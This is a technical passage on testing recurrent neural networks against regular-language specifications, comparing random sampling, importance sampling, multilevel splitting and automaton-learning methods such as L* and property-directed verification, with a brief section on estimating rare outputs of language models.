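A tester who knows the letter probabilities in use but not the word lengths can mix several generators, for example by picking one of ten stopping probabilities (1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/1,024) at random for each word. For any q of at least 1/1,024, one of the ten lies between q/2 and q. The generator with that stopping probability gives every word at least half its probability in use, and the tester picks it one time in ten, so c is at most 20. A test at ε/20 therefore guarantees μ_Q < ε for every such q, which covers average lengths of up to 1,023 letters. At ε = γ = 0.0005, the test takes about 304,000 words averaging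 204 letters. Covering the same range with p = 1/1,024 alone would require c = 1,024, and therefore about 15.6 million words averaging five times that length.

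## Samplers that look for likely violations

Only a forbidden word can be a counterexample, so a generator that rarely produces forbidden words wastes most of its draws. A tester who knows the specification can leave out the permitted words without distorting P. Targeting the forbidden words that the network *accepts* is harder because it requires information about the network, and a run without counterexamples may then fail to bound μ.

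### Drawing only forbidden words

For each state s of A, let v(s) be the probability that the generator, continuing from s, produces a word that A rejects. These are the numbers x_s of the previous section, which the tester finds by solving one linear equation per state, and v(q₀) is P(forbidden words). The tester can build a new generator from them. In state s, it

- stops with probability p·[s rejects]/v(s), where [s rejects] is 1 if s is non-final and 0 if it is final;
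- emits the letter a with probability (1 − p)·p_a·v(δ(s, a))/v(s), and moves to δ(s, a).

These probabilities add up to 1 by the equation for v(s). The generator cannot stop in a final state, and it enters only states from which a forbidden word can follow, because v is zero in all others.

A word's probability is the product of its step probabilities. The v in the numerator of each step cancels the v in the denominator of the next, which leaves P(w)/v(q₀). This is the probability of w under P, given that w is forbidden, so forbidden words keep the same relative probabilities they had under P.

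In the running example with p = 0.1, the state reached after i b's has v = 0.45¹⁰⁻ⁱ, "safe" has v = 0 and "violated" has v = 1. Until the tenth b, the generator emits b with probability 0.45/0.45 = 1. After that it behaves like the original generator, so every word consists of ten b's followed by an ordinary random word. The XML specification with two tag names changes the generator much less, because it already forbids 63% of the original generator's words. At the start, the probability of each opening tag rises from 0.225 to 0.275, the probability of each closing tag stays at 0.225, and the probability of stopping falls from 0.1 to 0.

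If μ ≥ ε, the network accepts at least a share ε/P(forbidden words) of the words from the new generator. Putting this share into the zero-counterexample bound gives

n = P(forbidden words)·ln(1/γ)/ε.

For the running example at ε = 0.00001 and γ = 0.01, the number of words falls from 460,517 to about 157.

If the tester already checks each word against the DFA before running the network, sampling this way reduces the number of words drawn but not the number of network runs. The plain test draws 460,517 words, of which about 157 on average are forbidden, and the network runs only on those. The other draws take about four million table lookups, which a computer finishes in seconds.

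The saving matters when forbidden words are much rarer. For the rule against four a's in a row over a 64-letter alphabet, the plain generator needs about 750 million draws to produce 300 forbidden words, and the new one needs 300. About 98.6% of those words contain one run of exactly four a's and no other violation, because a fifth a or a second run is unlikely. These words are one edit away from being permitted, and van der Poel and colleagues found much higher error rates on such strings.

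When the rule forbids words beginning with twenty b's, the plain test almost always passes the network that accepts every word, but the first word from the new generator is a counterexample. At ε = 0.0005, the formula above gives a sample size of less than one word in this case, so the tester should instead set the tolerance on the share of forbidden words that the network accepts.

### Uniform words of a fixed length

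Some tests need forbidden words of one particular length. Bernardi and Giménez (2010), in *A Linear Algorithm for the Random Sampling from Regular Languages*, draw a word of length n uniformly at random from the words of that length in a regular language. They start from an older method that uses counts in place of the probabilities v(s). Let ℓ(s, i) be the number of words of length i that lead from s to a rejecting state. Then ℓ(s, 0) is 1 if s rejects and 0 otherwise, and ℓ(s, i) is the sum of ℓ(δ(s, a), i − 1) over all letters a. From state s with i letters left, the generator picks a with probability ℓ(δ(s, a), i − 1)/ℓ(s, i).

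Of the 16 four-letter words over {a, b}, eight are forbidden by a rule against two a's in a row. Five of these eight begin with a, so a sampler that draws uniformly from them picks a as the first letter with probability 5/8. Four of those five continue with another a, so the second letter is then a with probability 4/5. The word now breaks the rule whatever follows, so each of the last two letters is a or b with probability 1/2. The word aaba therefore has probability 5/8 × 4/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, the same as each of the other seven forbidden words.

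The counts grow exponentially with length, and the method stores them for every length up to n, so its memory use grows as n². Bernardi and Giménez instead pick the state in the middle of the word first, then the states in the middle of each half, and so on. If n is a power of two, this needs counts only for the lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on. With rounded numbers and strict control of the rounding error, the average time grows only linearly with n, and the sampling remains exactly uniform. They report that the method can generate words of a billion letters on an ordinary PC.

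However, the method has to count paths between every pair of states. Its preparation time grows with the cube of the number of states, according to *A new dichotomic algorithm for the uniform random generation of words*, which proposes an alternative. The older method is usually enough for the word lengths in this literature. For example, it needs only 15,000 counts for a DFA with 30 states and words of 500 letters.

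If all letters are equally likely under P, words of the same length have the same probability, so sampling uniformly from the forbidden words of length m is the same as sampling from P given that the word is forbidden and has length m. The tester can therefore also use uniform samples to estimate μ, by multiplying the acceptance rate at each length by the probability that P draws a forbidden word of that length and adding up the results. If the letters are not equally likely, the tester has to replace the counts with weighted sums.

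In one of their robustness tests, Khmelnitsky and colleagues used the method of Bernardi and Giménez to draw words from the neighbourhood of a given word. On two simple regular languages, these checks took 32.5 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 seconds for checks that changed the given word at random.

### Three samplers compared

Neither of the generators described so far uses what the tester has learned about the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested two samplers that do. They used them inside property-directed verification (PDV), which repeatedly looks for a word that the network R accepts and the current hypothesis automaton H rejects.

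The first of these samplers uses the method of Bernardi and Giménez to draw both accepted and rejected words from H. A heuristic makes repeated words less likely. H reflects what the learner has inferred about R so far, so this sampler uses the network indirectly.

The second uses the network's numerical output. It treats all words as a tree, with the empty word at the root and one branch from each word w to each extension wa, and explores this tree by A* search, which always extends the most promising word found so far. Barbot and colleagues had used a similar search in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021), mixed with random sampling. The network accepts w if its output val(w) exceeds 0.5, and the search ranks words by

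f(w) = 1/|val(w) − 0.5|.

It therefore tends to select words near the network's decision boundary. The table compares both with plain random words on the 138 specifications from the random-automata experiments, with a limit of 300 seconds per run.

| Sampler | Average time | Counterexamples found | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random words | 89 s | 94 | 14,647 |
| Words from the hypothesis DFA | 37.6 s | 109 | 12,857 |
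| A* search on the network | 176.6 s | 30 | 34,260 |

The hypothesis DFA did best on all three measures. The A* search ran the network more often than either alternative and found far fewer counterexamples. It averaged about 158,000 queries per counterexample, compared with 16,000 for words from the DFA.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues blame the scoring function, which does not direct the search toward likely mistakes. Words with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 both score 2.04, close to the minimum of 2, so words that the network wrongly accepts with high confidence rank as low as words it rejects with high confidence. The score also doesn't depend on A or H, so a word with an output near 0.5 ranks high even if accepting it would be harmless.

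A high score for w need not be a good guide to its extensions either, because a single letter can change the network's answer. In the running example, the network outputs 1 for every word, so every word scores 2 and the scores give the search no guidance. If the search breaks ties by length and then alphabetically, it reaches the word of ten b's after checking all 2,046 other words of at most ten letters. A more suitable score would favor words that have a high output and lead to a DFA state s from which rejection is likely, meaning that v(s) is large.

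### Why a search that finds nothing gives no bound

The bound for a clean run assumes independent draws from P, but in an A* search each word depends on the scores of the words before it. Apart from tie-breaking, the search is deterministic, so repeating it on the same network gives the same words. If the search stops after 10,000 words, a network that is right on all of these but accepts every other forbidden word will pass every time, however large μ is.

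The published averages suggest that this problem occurred in practice. If 176.6 seconds is the average length of a whole run, at most 81 of the 138 runs lasted the full 300 seconds. The A* search found no counterexample in 108 runs, so at least 27 of these ended early with the report "Property satisfied". The earlier plain random test had left only 16 specifications without a known counterexample, so at least 11 of these early passes were for specifications that the network violates.

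A sampler that avoids repeats also lacks independence, since each draw depends on the words already drawn. *Non-redundant random generation from weighted context-free languages* (2010) describes an exact version, which adds each drawn word to an excluded set and draws the next from the remaining words in proportion to their weights. This is equivalent to drawing from P and discarding repeats until there are n different words, so the clean-run bound still holds. The bound might not hold for the heuristic in the DFA-based sampler, which may change the probabilities of words in other ways.

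The tester can still use a guided search before the random test. A counterexample settles the question. If the search finds none, the tester draws fresh independent words and applies the bound only to those.

### Importance sampling

If the tester can calculate how likely the altered generator was to produce each word, importance sampling corrects for the change. The tester draws n words from a distribution Q that favours likely counterexamples. Each counterexample w then counts as P(w)/Q(w) instead of 1, and the total divided by n is the estimate of μ. The estimate is right on average because Q(w) × P(w)/Q(w) = P(w), provided that Q gives every counterexample a positive probability. Its variance is

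(1/n)·(Σ P(w)²/Q(w) − μ²), summed over all counterexamples w.

The ideal Q would draw only counterexamples, in the same proportions as P. Every weight would then equal μ and the variance would be zero, but constructing this Q requires already knowing the counterexamples. The main risk is that a counterexample much rarer under Q than under P contributes a very large term to the sum.

In the running example with p = 0.1, suppose Q picks b with probability 0.9 for the first ten letters and then returns to equally likely letters. About 12.2% of draws are counterexamples, and each has weight (0.5/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0028. Their product is 0.00034, the correct value of μ. Estimating μ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 720 words from Q, compared with 294,000 from P.

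If Q picks b with probability 0.9 throughout the word, the share of counterexamples stays at 12.2%, but the variance becomes infinite. Each a after the tenth b multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the sum of P(w)²/Q(w) over words of a given length grows by a factor of 2.5 with each additional letter. The tester sees many counterexamples, but most have tiny weights, so the estimate is usually well below μ. Only an occasional word with many a's raises it. With a constant letter probability, the variance is finite only if Q picks b with a probability below about 0.66.

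Importance sampling can also give a bound when a run finds no violations, using the transfer factor c from the previous section. If P(w) ≤ c·Q(w) for every forbidden word w, then c·ln(1/γ)/ε words from Q are enough. The Q that favours b only in the first ten letters has c = 0.0028, so it needs about 1,290 words at ε = 0.00001 and γ = 0.01. The exact generator of forbidden words has c = P(forbidden words) = 0.00034, so it needs only the 157 words given earlier.

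The exact generator has the smallest possible c, because adding up the inequality over all forbidden words gives P(forbidden words) ≤ c, with equality only for that generator. A distribution that uses the network's output to favour some forbidden words must make others rarer, which raises c. It may find counterexamples sooner, but if it finds none, this argument requires more sampled words for the same guarantee.

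### Multilevel splitting

Another way to estimate a small probability is to divide the rare event into steps that are each fairly common. In the running example, the tester can first estimate how often a word begins with two b's, then how often those words begin with four, and so on up to ten. Each of the five conditional probabilities is 0.45² = 0.2025, and their product is 0.00034.

With 1,000 words per step, the tester keeps the roughly 200 words that reach the next level and copies them until there are 1,000 again. It then changes the copies at random so that they differ from one another, rejecting any change that would take a word back below the level. If these changes produced independent words at every level, the estimate of μ would have a standard error of about 14% of μ. A plain sample of the same size, 5,000 words, contains only 1.7 counterexamples on average, and its standard error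 is about 77% of μ.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to networks with real-valued inputs. The authors chose it over importance sampling, which scales poorly with the number of input dimensions, as can happen when weights multiply letter by letter like those above. Their method needs a score that is negative when the network satisfies the property and zero or more when the network violates it. In most of their experiments, each new level is the score that the highest-scoring tenth of the current samples reach. The Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects each change so that the samples keep the right distribution above the level.

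If the network has no counterexample, the levels may never reach zero, in which case the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore have it stop and return zero once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold P_min.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts collisions between two cars, for which exact verifiers had proved or disproved 500 properties. The network violated 172 of these, and splitting found a counterexample for each one. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs missed eight. If a violation had probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, 10¹⁰ independent draws would miss it only 5% of the time, so the eight missed violations were probably about that rare or rarer. Splitting typically took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling where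 both were feasible.

An estimate of zero is weaker evidence than a run of independent draws that finds no violations. The surviving samples are copies of common ancestors, and they stay similar if they are changed too few times between levels. They may then all gather in one region and miss a violation elsewhere. P_min limits how small an estimate the method will report, but it has no associated failure probability γ.

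Webb and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate is right on average, but the proof assumes perfect sampling at each level and a score whose distribution has no jumps. Under P, single words have positive probability (the empty word has probability 0.1 when p = 0.1), so the distribution of any score has jumps. The tester can avoid the second assumption by fixing the levels in advance, but then has to guess suitable levels.

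The other problem is finding a score that rises gradually toward a violation. The number of opening b's does this in the running example, but that count comes from the specification. The network's output is 1 for every word, so it provides no intermediate levels. A trained network's output may change more gradually, or it may switch abruptly after a particular letter, in which case splitting would help little.

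### Rare outputs of language models

The closest tests on networks that read discrete sequences used transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random input makes a chosen token t (a word or part of a word) the model's top prediction. The model is deterministic because it always outputs its top prediction, and the input tokens are drawn independently. This is nearly the same problem as estimating μ, except that the event is the model outputting t rather than the network accepting a forbidden word.

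Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. The target outputs had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. If none of that many plain samples produced the target output, they would show only that its probability is below about 0.00005, at γ = 0.05.

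Two of their methods use importance sampling. The first raises the probability of each input token according to how much it increases the target's score on average, which it estimates from gradients. It treats the positions in the input as independent. The second gives an input x a probability proportional to

P(x)·exp(score of the target on x / T),

where the temperature T controls how strongly the score matters. It explores this distribution by replacing one token at a time. The second method can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter only together. It did better on the larger models, and the first did better on the smaller ones. Wu and Hilton think that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

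Importance sampling still has to find an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the cryptographic hash SHA-256 of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. They therefore also tried a method that doesn't need to find a trigger. For each of n inputs, it records the vector of activations just before the output layer and splits it into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to give n² artificial vectors, and estimates the probability as the share of these that would produce the target output. The method assumes the two parts are independent, and it did worse than both importance-sampling methods.

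That ranking depends partly on how one scores an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a tester would not know those probabilities in practice. They introduce an error measure that is defined at zero, and report that both importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest outputs.

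Parulekar and Liu also adapt multilevel splitting to language models. Because text is discrete, they change the activation vector before the output layer instead of the input. They fit a probability distribution to the activations from random inputs, then raise the target token's lead over the other tokens level by level. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. In a safety test, underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates because they can let a bad network pass.

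The comparison is least reliable for the rarest outputs. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 2³² samples contain about four hits, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu warn that some of the activation vectors they reach may not correspond to any text. They present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

Their survey of related work includes two other recent methods for rare outputs. Dorman and colleagues (2026) sample whole texts from distributions that make the rare event more likely. Angell and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt and estimate how often a model's random choices lead to a harmful answer. The second method does not carry over to an RNN that always gives the same verdict on the same word.

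### Applying these methods to an RNN

The exact generator of forbidden words works with any network that returns verdicts. Importance sampling with a Q chosen in advance does too, because the tester can calculate both P(w) and Q(w). The methods of Wu and Hilton also need a numerical output, and they use gradients to choose replacements from a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. With an alphabet of five letters, a tester could try all four replacements at a position instead of using gradients. Wu and Hilton's inputs have a fixed number of random tokens, whereas words drawn from P vary in length, so the simplest adaptation is to treat each length separately.

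The output function g computes the verdict from an RNN's final state hₙ, so hₙ plays the same role as the activation vector in a transformer. A tester could draw forbidden words with the exact generator, fit a distribution to their final states, and use splitting to estimate how often g would accept. This requires access to the network's states, and the result would depend on how well the fitted distribution describes rare states. The method would not produce a specific word to check when the estimate is high. Webb, Wu, Parulekar and their colleagues did not use RNNs in their experiments, so their results do not show how much any of these methods would save on one.

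## Measured speed and yield against automaton-learning methods

Khmelnitsky and colleagues checked 138 specifications with the plain random test and with two methods that learn a DFA from the network. The random test found counterexamples for the most specifications. Property-directed verification (PDV), the method they propose, took less than a quarter of the random test's time on average and found much shorter counterexamples, but much of the time difference comes from the large sample size in the published random test.

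### How L* learns a DFA

Both learning methods build on L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown regular language from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. Membership queries are used to check whether the language contains a given word. Equivalence queries are used to check whether a hypothesis DFA accepts exactly the language. If it does not, the teacher must supply a word on which the two differ.

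L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a word, each column for an ending, and each cell records whether the language contains the word followed by the ending. Two words whose rows differ must lead to different states, because some ending is accepted after one and rejected after the other. L* treats words with identical rows as leading to the same state until there is evidence against this. It adds rows until every one-letter extension of a known state matches a known state, which gives a next state for every letter, and then proposes a DFA. If the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds columns that split wrongly merged states. For a regular language, it ends with the smallest possible DFA, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of that DFA and the length of the longest counterexample.

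When the teacher is an RNN, a membership query is one run of the network, and a comparison on random words usually replaces the equivalence query.

Suppose a network rejects exactly the words that begin with ten b's. L* first queries the empty word, a and b. The network accepts all three, so the first hypothesis has a single state and accepts every word. The word of ten b's is a counterexample. One common version of L* then adds every ending of that word as a column, from the empty ending to all ten b's. In the row for i b's, the entry is "reject" exactly for endings of at least 10 − i b's, so the rows for zero to ten b's all differ. The row for a contains only "accept" and gives a twelfth state. The second hypothesis is therefore the 12-state specification.

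### Learning first, or checking while learning

The learn-then-check method (AAMC) runs L* until a hypothesis passes the random comparison or the learner reaches a limit. A model checker then searches for a word that the final hypothesis accepts and the specification A rejects. If the checker finds such a word, AAMC reports it. Otherwise, AAMC reports that the property is satisfied.

The word may be a spurious counterexample, which the hypothesis accepts but the network rejects. Suppose the tester applies AAMC to the network that obeys the ten-b's rule, with ε = 0.001, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.1. The first comparison uses 3,689 words, and about 28% of such samples contain no word that begins with ten b's. In that case, AAMC keeps the hypothesis that accepts everything, and the model checker reports the word of ten b's, although the network rejects it. The hypothesis still meets AAMC's statistical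 guarantee because it is wrong on only 0.034% of draws, but the model checker goes directly to one of those rare words.

PDV puts such words to use. It works as follows:

1. L* queries the network and proposes a hypothesis H.
2. A model checker looks for a word that H accepts and A rejects.
3. If there is one, PDV runs the network on it. If the network accepts, PDV reports a counterexample. If not, L* uses the word to correct H, and PDV returns to step 1.
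4. If there is none, PDV draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. L* uses any such word to correct H. If none turns up, PDV reports "Property satisfied".

PDV needs four runs on the network that accepts every word. Three produce the first hypothesis, and the fourth confirms that the network accepts the word of ten b's. At p = 0.1, the random test draws 2,940 words on average to find a counterexample. If the rule concerns twenty b's, PDV still needs four runs, while the random test almost always finds no counterexample.

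This example suits PDV unusually well because the network ignores the rule altogether. If a network broke the rule only on a few unrelated words, early hypotheses would not help locate those words, and PDV would also depend on random sampling to find them.

PDV requires less of its hypothesis H than AAMC does. H may accept words that the network rejects, as long as the specification A permits them, so H can leave out many details of the network. AAMC corrects errors in both directions, whether or not they matter to the specification.

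The scheme comes from black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (2002) developed for finite-state systems. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, extend it to systems that behave randomly. One run cannot establish whether such a system violates its specification, so they run it repeatedly and apply a statistical hypothesis test. If the test finds no difference between the system and the learned model, they also fall back on random inputs.

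### The experiment with 138 specifications

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with at most 30 states over a five-letter alphabet. They trained an LSTM on words labelled by each DFA and kept it only if its training accuracy exceeded 95%. For each network they kept, they made up to five specifications by turning some of the DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones. A network that had learned its DFA perfectly would satisfy all of these specifications, so every counterexample is a learning error.

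The tolerance and the failure probability were both 0.0005, and each run had a ten-minute limit. The last column of the table, calculated from the published averages, gives the total time for all 138 specifications divided by the number for which the method found a counterexample.

| Method | Average time | Specifications with a counterexample | Average counterexample length | Average membership queries | Time per success |
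|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test (SMC) | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 | 104 s |
| AAMC | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 | 2,042 s |
| PDV | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 | 27 s |

AAMC did worst by a wide margin. Its final automata averaged 319 states, although the DFAs used to train the networks had at most 30. PDV's averaged 26. This is probably because L* treats a network's mistakes as part of the language and tries to reproduce them. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) reports the same problem with its own L*-based extraction method. On networks that had not learned their language properly, the method soon found several misclassified words, built a large DFA and ran out of time.

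The random test found counterexamples for 13 more specifications than PDV. PDV's 138 runs took about 2,900 seconds in total, so at most four can have reached the ten-minute time limit. At least 25 of its 29 runs without a counterexample must therefore have ended with "Property satisfied". The random test found counterexamples for all but 16 specifications, so PDV passed at least nine specifications that the network violates.

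These passes are consistent with PDV's guarantee, which allows a violation probability of up to 0.0005. However, PDV was faster partly because it stopped before finding faults that a longer search could find. Its yield also varies with the set-up. In the comparison of samplers, which had a limit of 300 seconds, PDV with plain random words found only 94.

### What the sample size does to the comparison

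The random test averaged 286,063 network runs in 92 seconds, or about 3,100 a second. If each word takes one run, the 16.6 million words that the published formula requires would take about 89 minutes, nearly nine times the limit. At this speed, the random test could only find a counterexample or run out of time, and could never report "Property satisfied".

If the 16 runs without a counterexample all lasted ten minutes, they took 9,600 of the random test's 12,696 seconds, about three quarters. The other 122 runs then averaged about 25 seconds, close to PDV's overall average of 21. On this assumption, most of the random test's apparent slowness comes from a few specifications for which it drew far more words than its guarantee needed.

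The zero-counterexample bound requires 15,202 words, which take about five seconds to test at the same speed. With this sample size, the random test would have given the same guarantee as PDV in about a quarter of PDV's average time. PDV's first inclusion test already uses a sample of about this size.

The random test would also have lost some of its 122 successes if it had been stopped after five seconds. The averages are not enough to determine how many. If each successful run took about 25 seconds, nearly all would be lost. But the same average could come from 110 runs that took one second and 12 that took about four minutes, and then only the 12 would be lost.

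The longer search does give a stronger guarantee. In ten minutes the random test can draw about 1.87 million words, and if none is a counterexample, μ is below 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ at γ = 0.0005. This bound is about 120 times stricter than the tolerance PDV uses when it passes a network. A better comparison would either hold every method to the same guarantee and measure the time, or give them all the same time and count the counterexamples. In the second case, PDV would keep drawing random words after its first pass.

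The speeds also depend on word length, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues do not state the stopping probability they used. Words are shorter on average at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.01, so the network could process many more of them per second.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* had already reported the main results in September 2020, so the absolute times reflect older software and hardware. Faster hardware would help some methods more than others, because the random test can draw all its words in advance and run them through the network in large batches, whereas L* needs the answers to some queries to determine the next.

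### Short counterexamples and faulty flows

PDV's counterexamples were about a tenth as long as those of the random test. Short words are easier to understand, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues consider this one of PDV's main advantages. However, the comparison uses the random words as generated, without trying to shorten them. Shortening a 111-letter word by trying to delete each letter in turn takes at most 111 network runs, or less than a twentieth of a second at the speed above. The result may still be fairly long, so this would not necessarily match PDV.

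Unlike a single random word, a learned automaton has loops that can connect one counterexample to many others. In one case, PDV found the counterexample abcee, and the letters abce led from the initial state of the hypothesis DFA back to itself. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore tested the words (abce)ⁿe for n from 1 to 100. The network accepted all 100 words, although the specification rejected them. They call such a family of counterexamples a faulty flow.

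To automate the search, they combined the hypothesis H and the specification A into one machine whose states each pair a state of H with a state of A. For every way of splitting a counterexample into a beginning w₁ and an end w₂, they looked for loops ℓ that start and end at the pair reached after w₁. They then ran the network on the words w₁ℓⁿw₂ for n from 1 to 100. Each such word ends in the same state of A as the original counterexample, so A rejects it too. They declared a faulty flow if the network accepted more than 20 of the 100 words.

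This procedure found faulty flows for 81 of PDV's 109 counterexamples, or 74%. The threshold is lenient, since a network can meet it while correctly rejecting 79 of the 100 words. The search can also try several splits and loops for each counterexample, which gives it more chances to succeed. Even so, every accepted word is a confirmed counterexample, and a loop gives a developer a specific pattern to investigate.

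A random test would rarely find the flow in the example. With five equally likely letters, it would draw a word from the flow about once in 53,000 tries at p = 0.1, and about once in 330,000 at p = 0.01. Nearly all of this probability comes from the shortest word, abcee. The test may find a different counterexample for the same network much sooner.

### Contact sequences

A second experiment used records of who met whom in places such as hospitals, schools and workplaces. Each letter is a person, and a word is a valid contact sequence if each person in it met the next, with each meeting later than the one before. Such sequences can trace how an infection might spread. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven LSTMs to recognise them, with an average test accuracy of 99%. The specification ignored the meeting times and required only that each person in the sequence had met the next at some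 point.

All three methods found a counterexample for every network. AAMC took 656 seconds on average and PDV took 0.41 seconds. All their counterexamples had two letters. The table compares the random test with PDV.

| Contact data | Random test, length | Random test, time | PDV, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, across households | 3 | 0.30 s | 0.22 s |
| Kenya, within households | 2 | 0.28 s | 0.27 s |
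| Workplace | 2 | 0.23 s | 0.77 s |
| Workplace, 2015 | 3 | 0.48 s | 1.11 s |
| High school, 2011 | 5 | 0.33 s | 0.19 s |
| Hospital | 7 | 0.24 s | 0.006 s |
| Conference | 71 | 1.51 s | 0.33 s |

Khmelnitsky and colleagues report an average counterexample length of 13.1 letters for the random test, though the seven lengths average 13.3. One counterexample of 71 letters accounts for most of this average. The other six average 3.7 letters, short enough that their length should hardly hinder anyone trying to understand the error. The run that produced the 71-letter counterexample also raises the random test's average time to 0.48 seconds. Without that run, the average is 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.43 for PDV on the same six networks.

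Counterexamples were too easy to find in these networks for the experiment to distinguish the two methods. The networks were trained on valid sequences of 5 to 15 people and on invalid sequences made by introducing breaks into valid ones. A two-letter counterexample is therefore shorter than any valid training sequence. It proves that the network accepts a pair of people who never met, but it may show more about how the network handles very short inputs than about how it handles the sequences it would receive in use.

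Every AAMC run took more than 600 seconds, so the learner apparently used up its time limit on all seven networks. It built automata with 124 states on average, but the model checker then found a counterexample only two letters long. PDV found one of the same length from a two-state hypothesis each time.

### Timings for robustness

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also timed checks of adversarial robustness around single words, with ε = γ = 0.01. On two simple languages, PDV took 15.7 seconds on average. The random test took 24.0 seconds with random changes to the given word and 32.5 seconds with uniform draws from its neighbourhood.

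One of these languages contains all words of even length over {a, b}, and the permitted changes substitute letters without changing a word's length. The other contains words that begin and end with c, and the permitted changes keep a word inside the language. Two further tests, on a communication protocol and an online shop, inserted a dummy letter that does not affect the correct answer. A network that had learned any of these languages would therefore be robust. All the networks reached 100% accuracy, and every method reported that they were robust. The experiment measured how long each method takes to pass a network, not how well it finds faults.

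The random test must check its whole sample before it can pass a network, so the sample size largely determines its time on passing networks. At these settings, the published formula gives 26,492 words, while the zero-counterexample bound gives 461. If the random test used the published formula and its time is proportional to the number of words, the smaller sample would have taken about 0.4 seconds instead of 24. PDV's first inclusion test needs 530 words, more than the smaller sample, so under the same assumptions, changing one line of the program would reverse the published ranking of the two methods.

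Khmelnitsky and colleagues attribute the statistical methods' speed on short words to being able to explore the whole neighbourhood, and their slowness on long words to the neighbourhood becoming too large. But neither sample-size formula depends on the neighbourhood's size. A simpler explanation is that the network takes longer to read longer words. This fits the protocol and shop results, where the random test's time grew linearly with word length while PDV usually took 10 to 20 seconds.

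### Balanced parentheses

The claim that random testing works poorly in practice predates PDV, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues cite Weiss and colleagues for it. Weiss and colleagues used random words to answer the equivalence queries of L* and compared this approach with one that examines the network's internal states.

The method divides the space of state vectors into regions, starting with a single one, and treats each region as a state of an approximate automaton. It explores this automaton and L*'s hypothesis in parallel until the two conflict, then runs the network on the words involved. If the hypothesis is wrong about one of them, L* receives that word as a counterexample. Otherwise, the region contains state vectors that behave differently, and the method splits it with a support-vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points. Every counterexample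 the method returns is real, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z, a 28-symbol alphabet. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds. The table shows how often the extracted DFA agreed with the network on its training words, and the deepest nesting at which the DFA handled parentheses correctly.

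| Network | Agreement, state regions | Agreement, random words | Depth, state regions | Depth, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

On the GRU, the state-based method found ten counterexamples in about 50 seconds. Random sampling found one after 0.4 seconds and a second 32.6 seconds later, but no more after that. On the LSTM, the state-based method found nine counterexamples and random sampling found three, the third of which took 231.5 seconds to find.

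The random sampler drew up to 1,000 words of each length, starting with the shortest. This schedule was a poor choice for the task. The simplest counterexamples to a DFA that handles only unnested parentheses are words that leave (()) when the letters are removed. About one in 21,900 uniformly drawn words of length 7 has this form, compared with about one in 79 of length 56, which is still within the training lengths. A sampler that began with longer words could therefore have refuted this DFA almost at once, if the network classified such words correctly. The experiment gives good evidence for the state-based method, but its evidence against random testing comes from one sampling schedule and two networks.

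Both networks had reached 100% accuracy on their training sets of more than 44,000 words. The state-based method still found an unbalanced word that the GRU accepts, while the random sampler found none. For a specification that forbids unbalanced words, such a word is the kind of counterexample the inclusion test looks for.

The size of the alphabet strongly affects random testing. An LSTM that recognises simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words, yet it wrongly accepts `25.net`, which the state-based method found within seconds. In 400 seconds, the random sampler found no counterexample beyond one that Weiss and colleagues had supplied. The alphabet has 38 symbols. Even if the network accepted every word made of two letters or digits followed by `.net`, a generator with p = 0.1 and equally likely symbols would produce such a word about once in 44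 million draws.

A GRU trained on simple lists in the JSON data format had an alphabet of eight symbols. It scored 100% on its training and test sets but wrongly accepts at least three four-symbol words, including `[0,F`, a list without its closing bracket. The same kind of generator would produce one of these three about once in 21,000 draws. That would take around seven seconds at the speed of the random test in the 138-specification experiment. Weiss and colleagues do not report a random search on this network, but the plain random test would probably have been competitive here.

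Later work has used random and systematic tests to check the extracted automata themselves. A public repository, *Extracting FSM From RNNs*, includes examples that refute automata produced by a refinement-based white-box method. Other examples compare two RNNs trained on the same data, or add to the training set the words that a network and its extracted automaton classify differently. These are forms of conformance testing, which checks a model against a system by running both on the same inputs.

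### Learning the errors instead of the network

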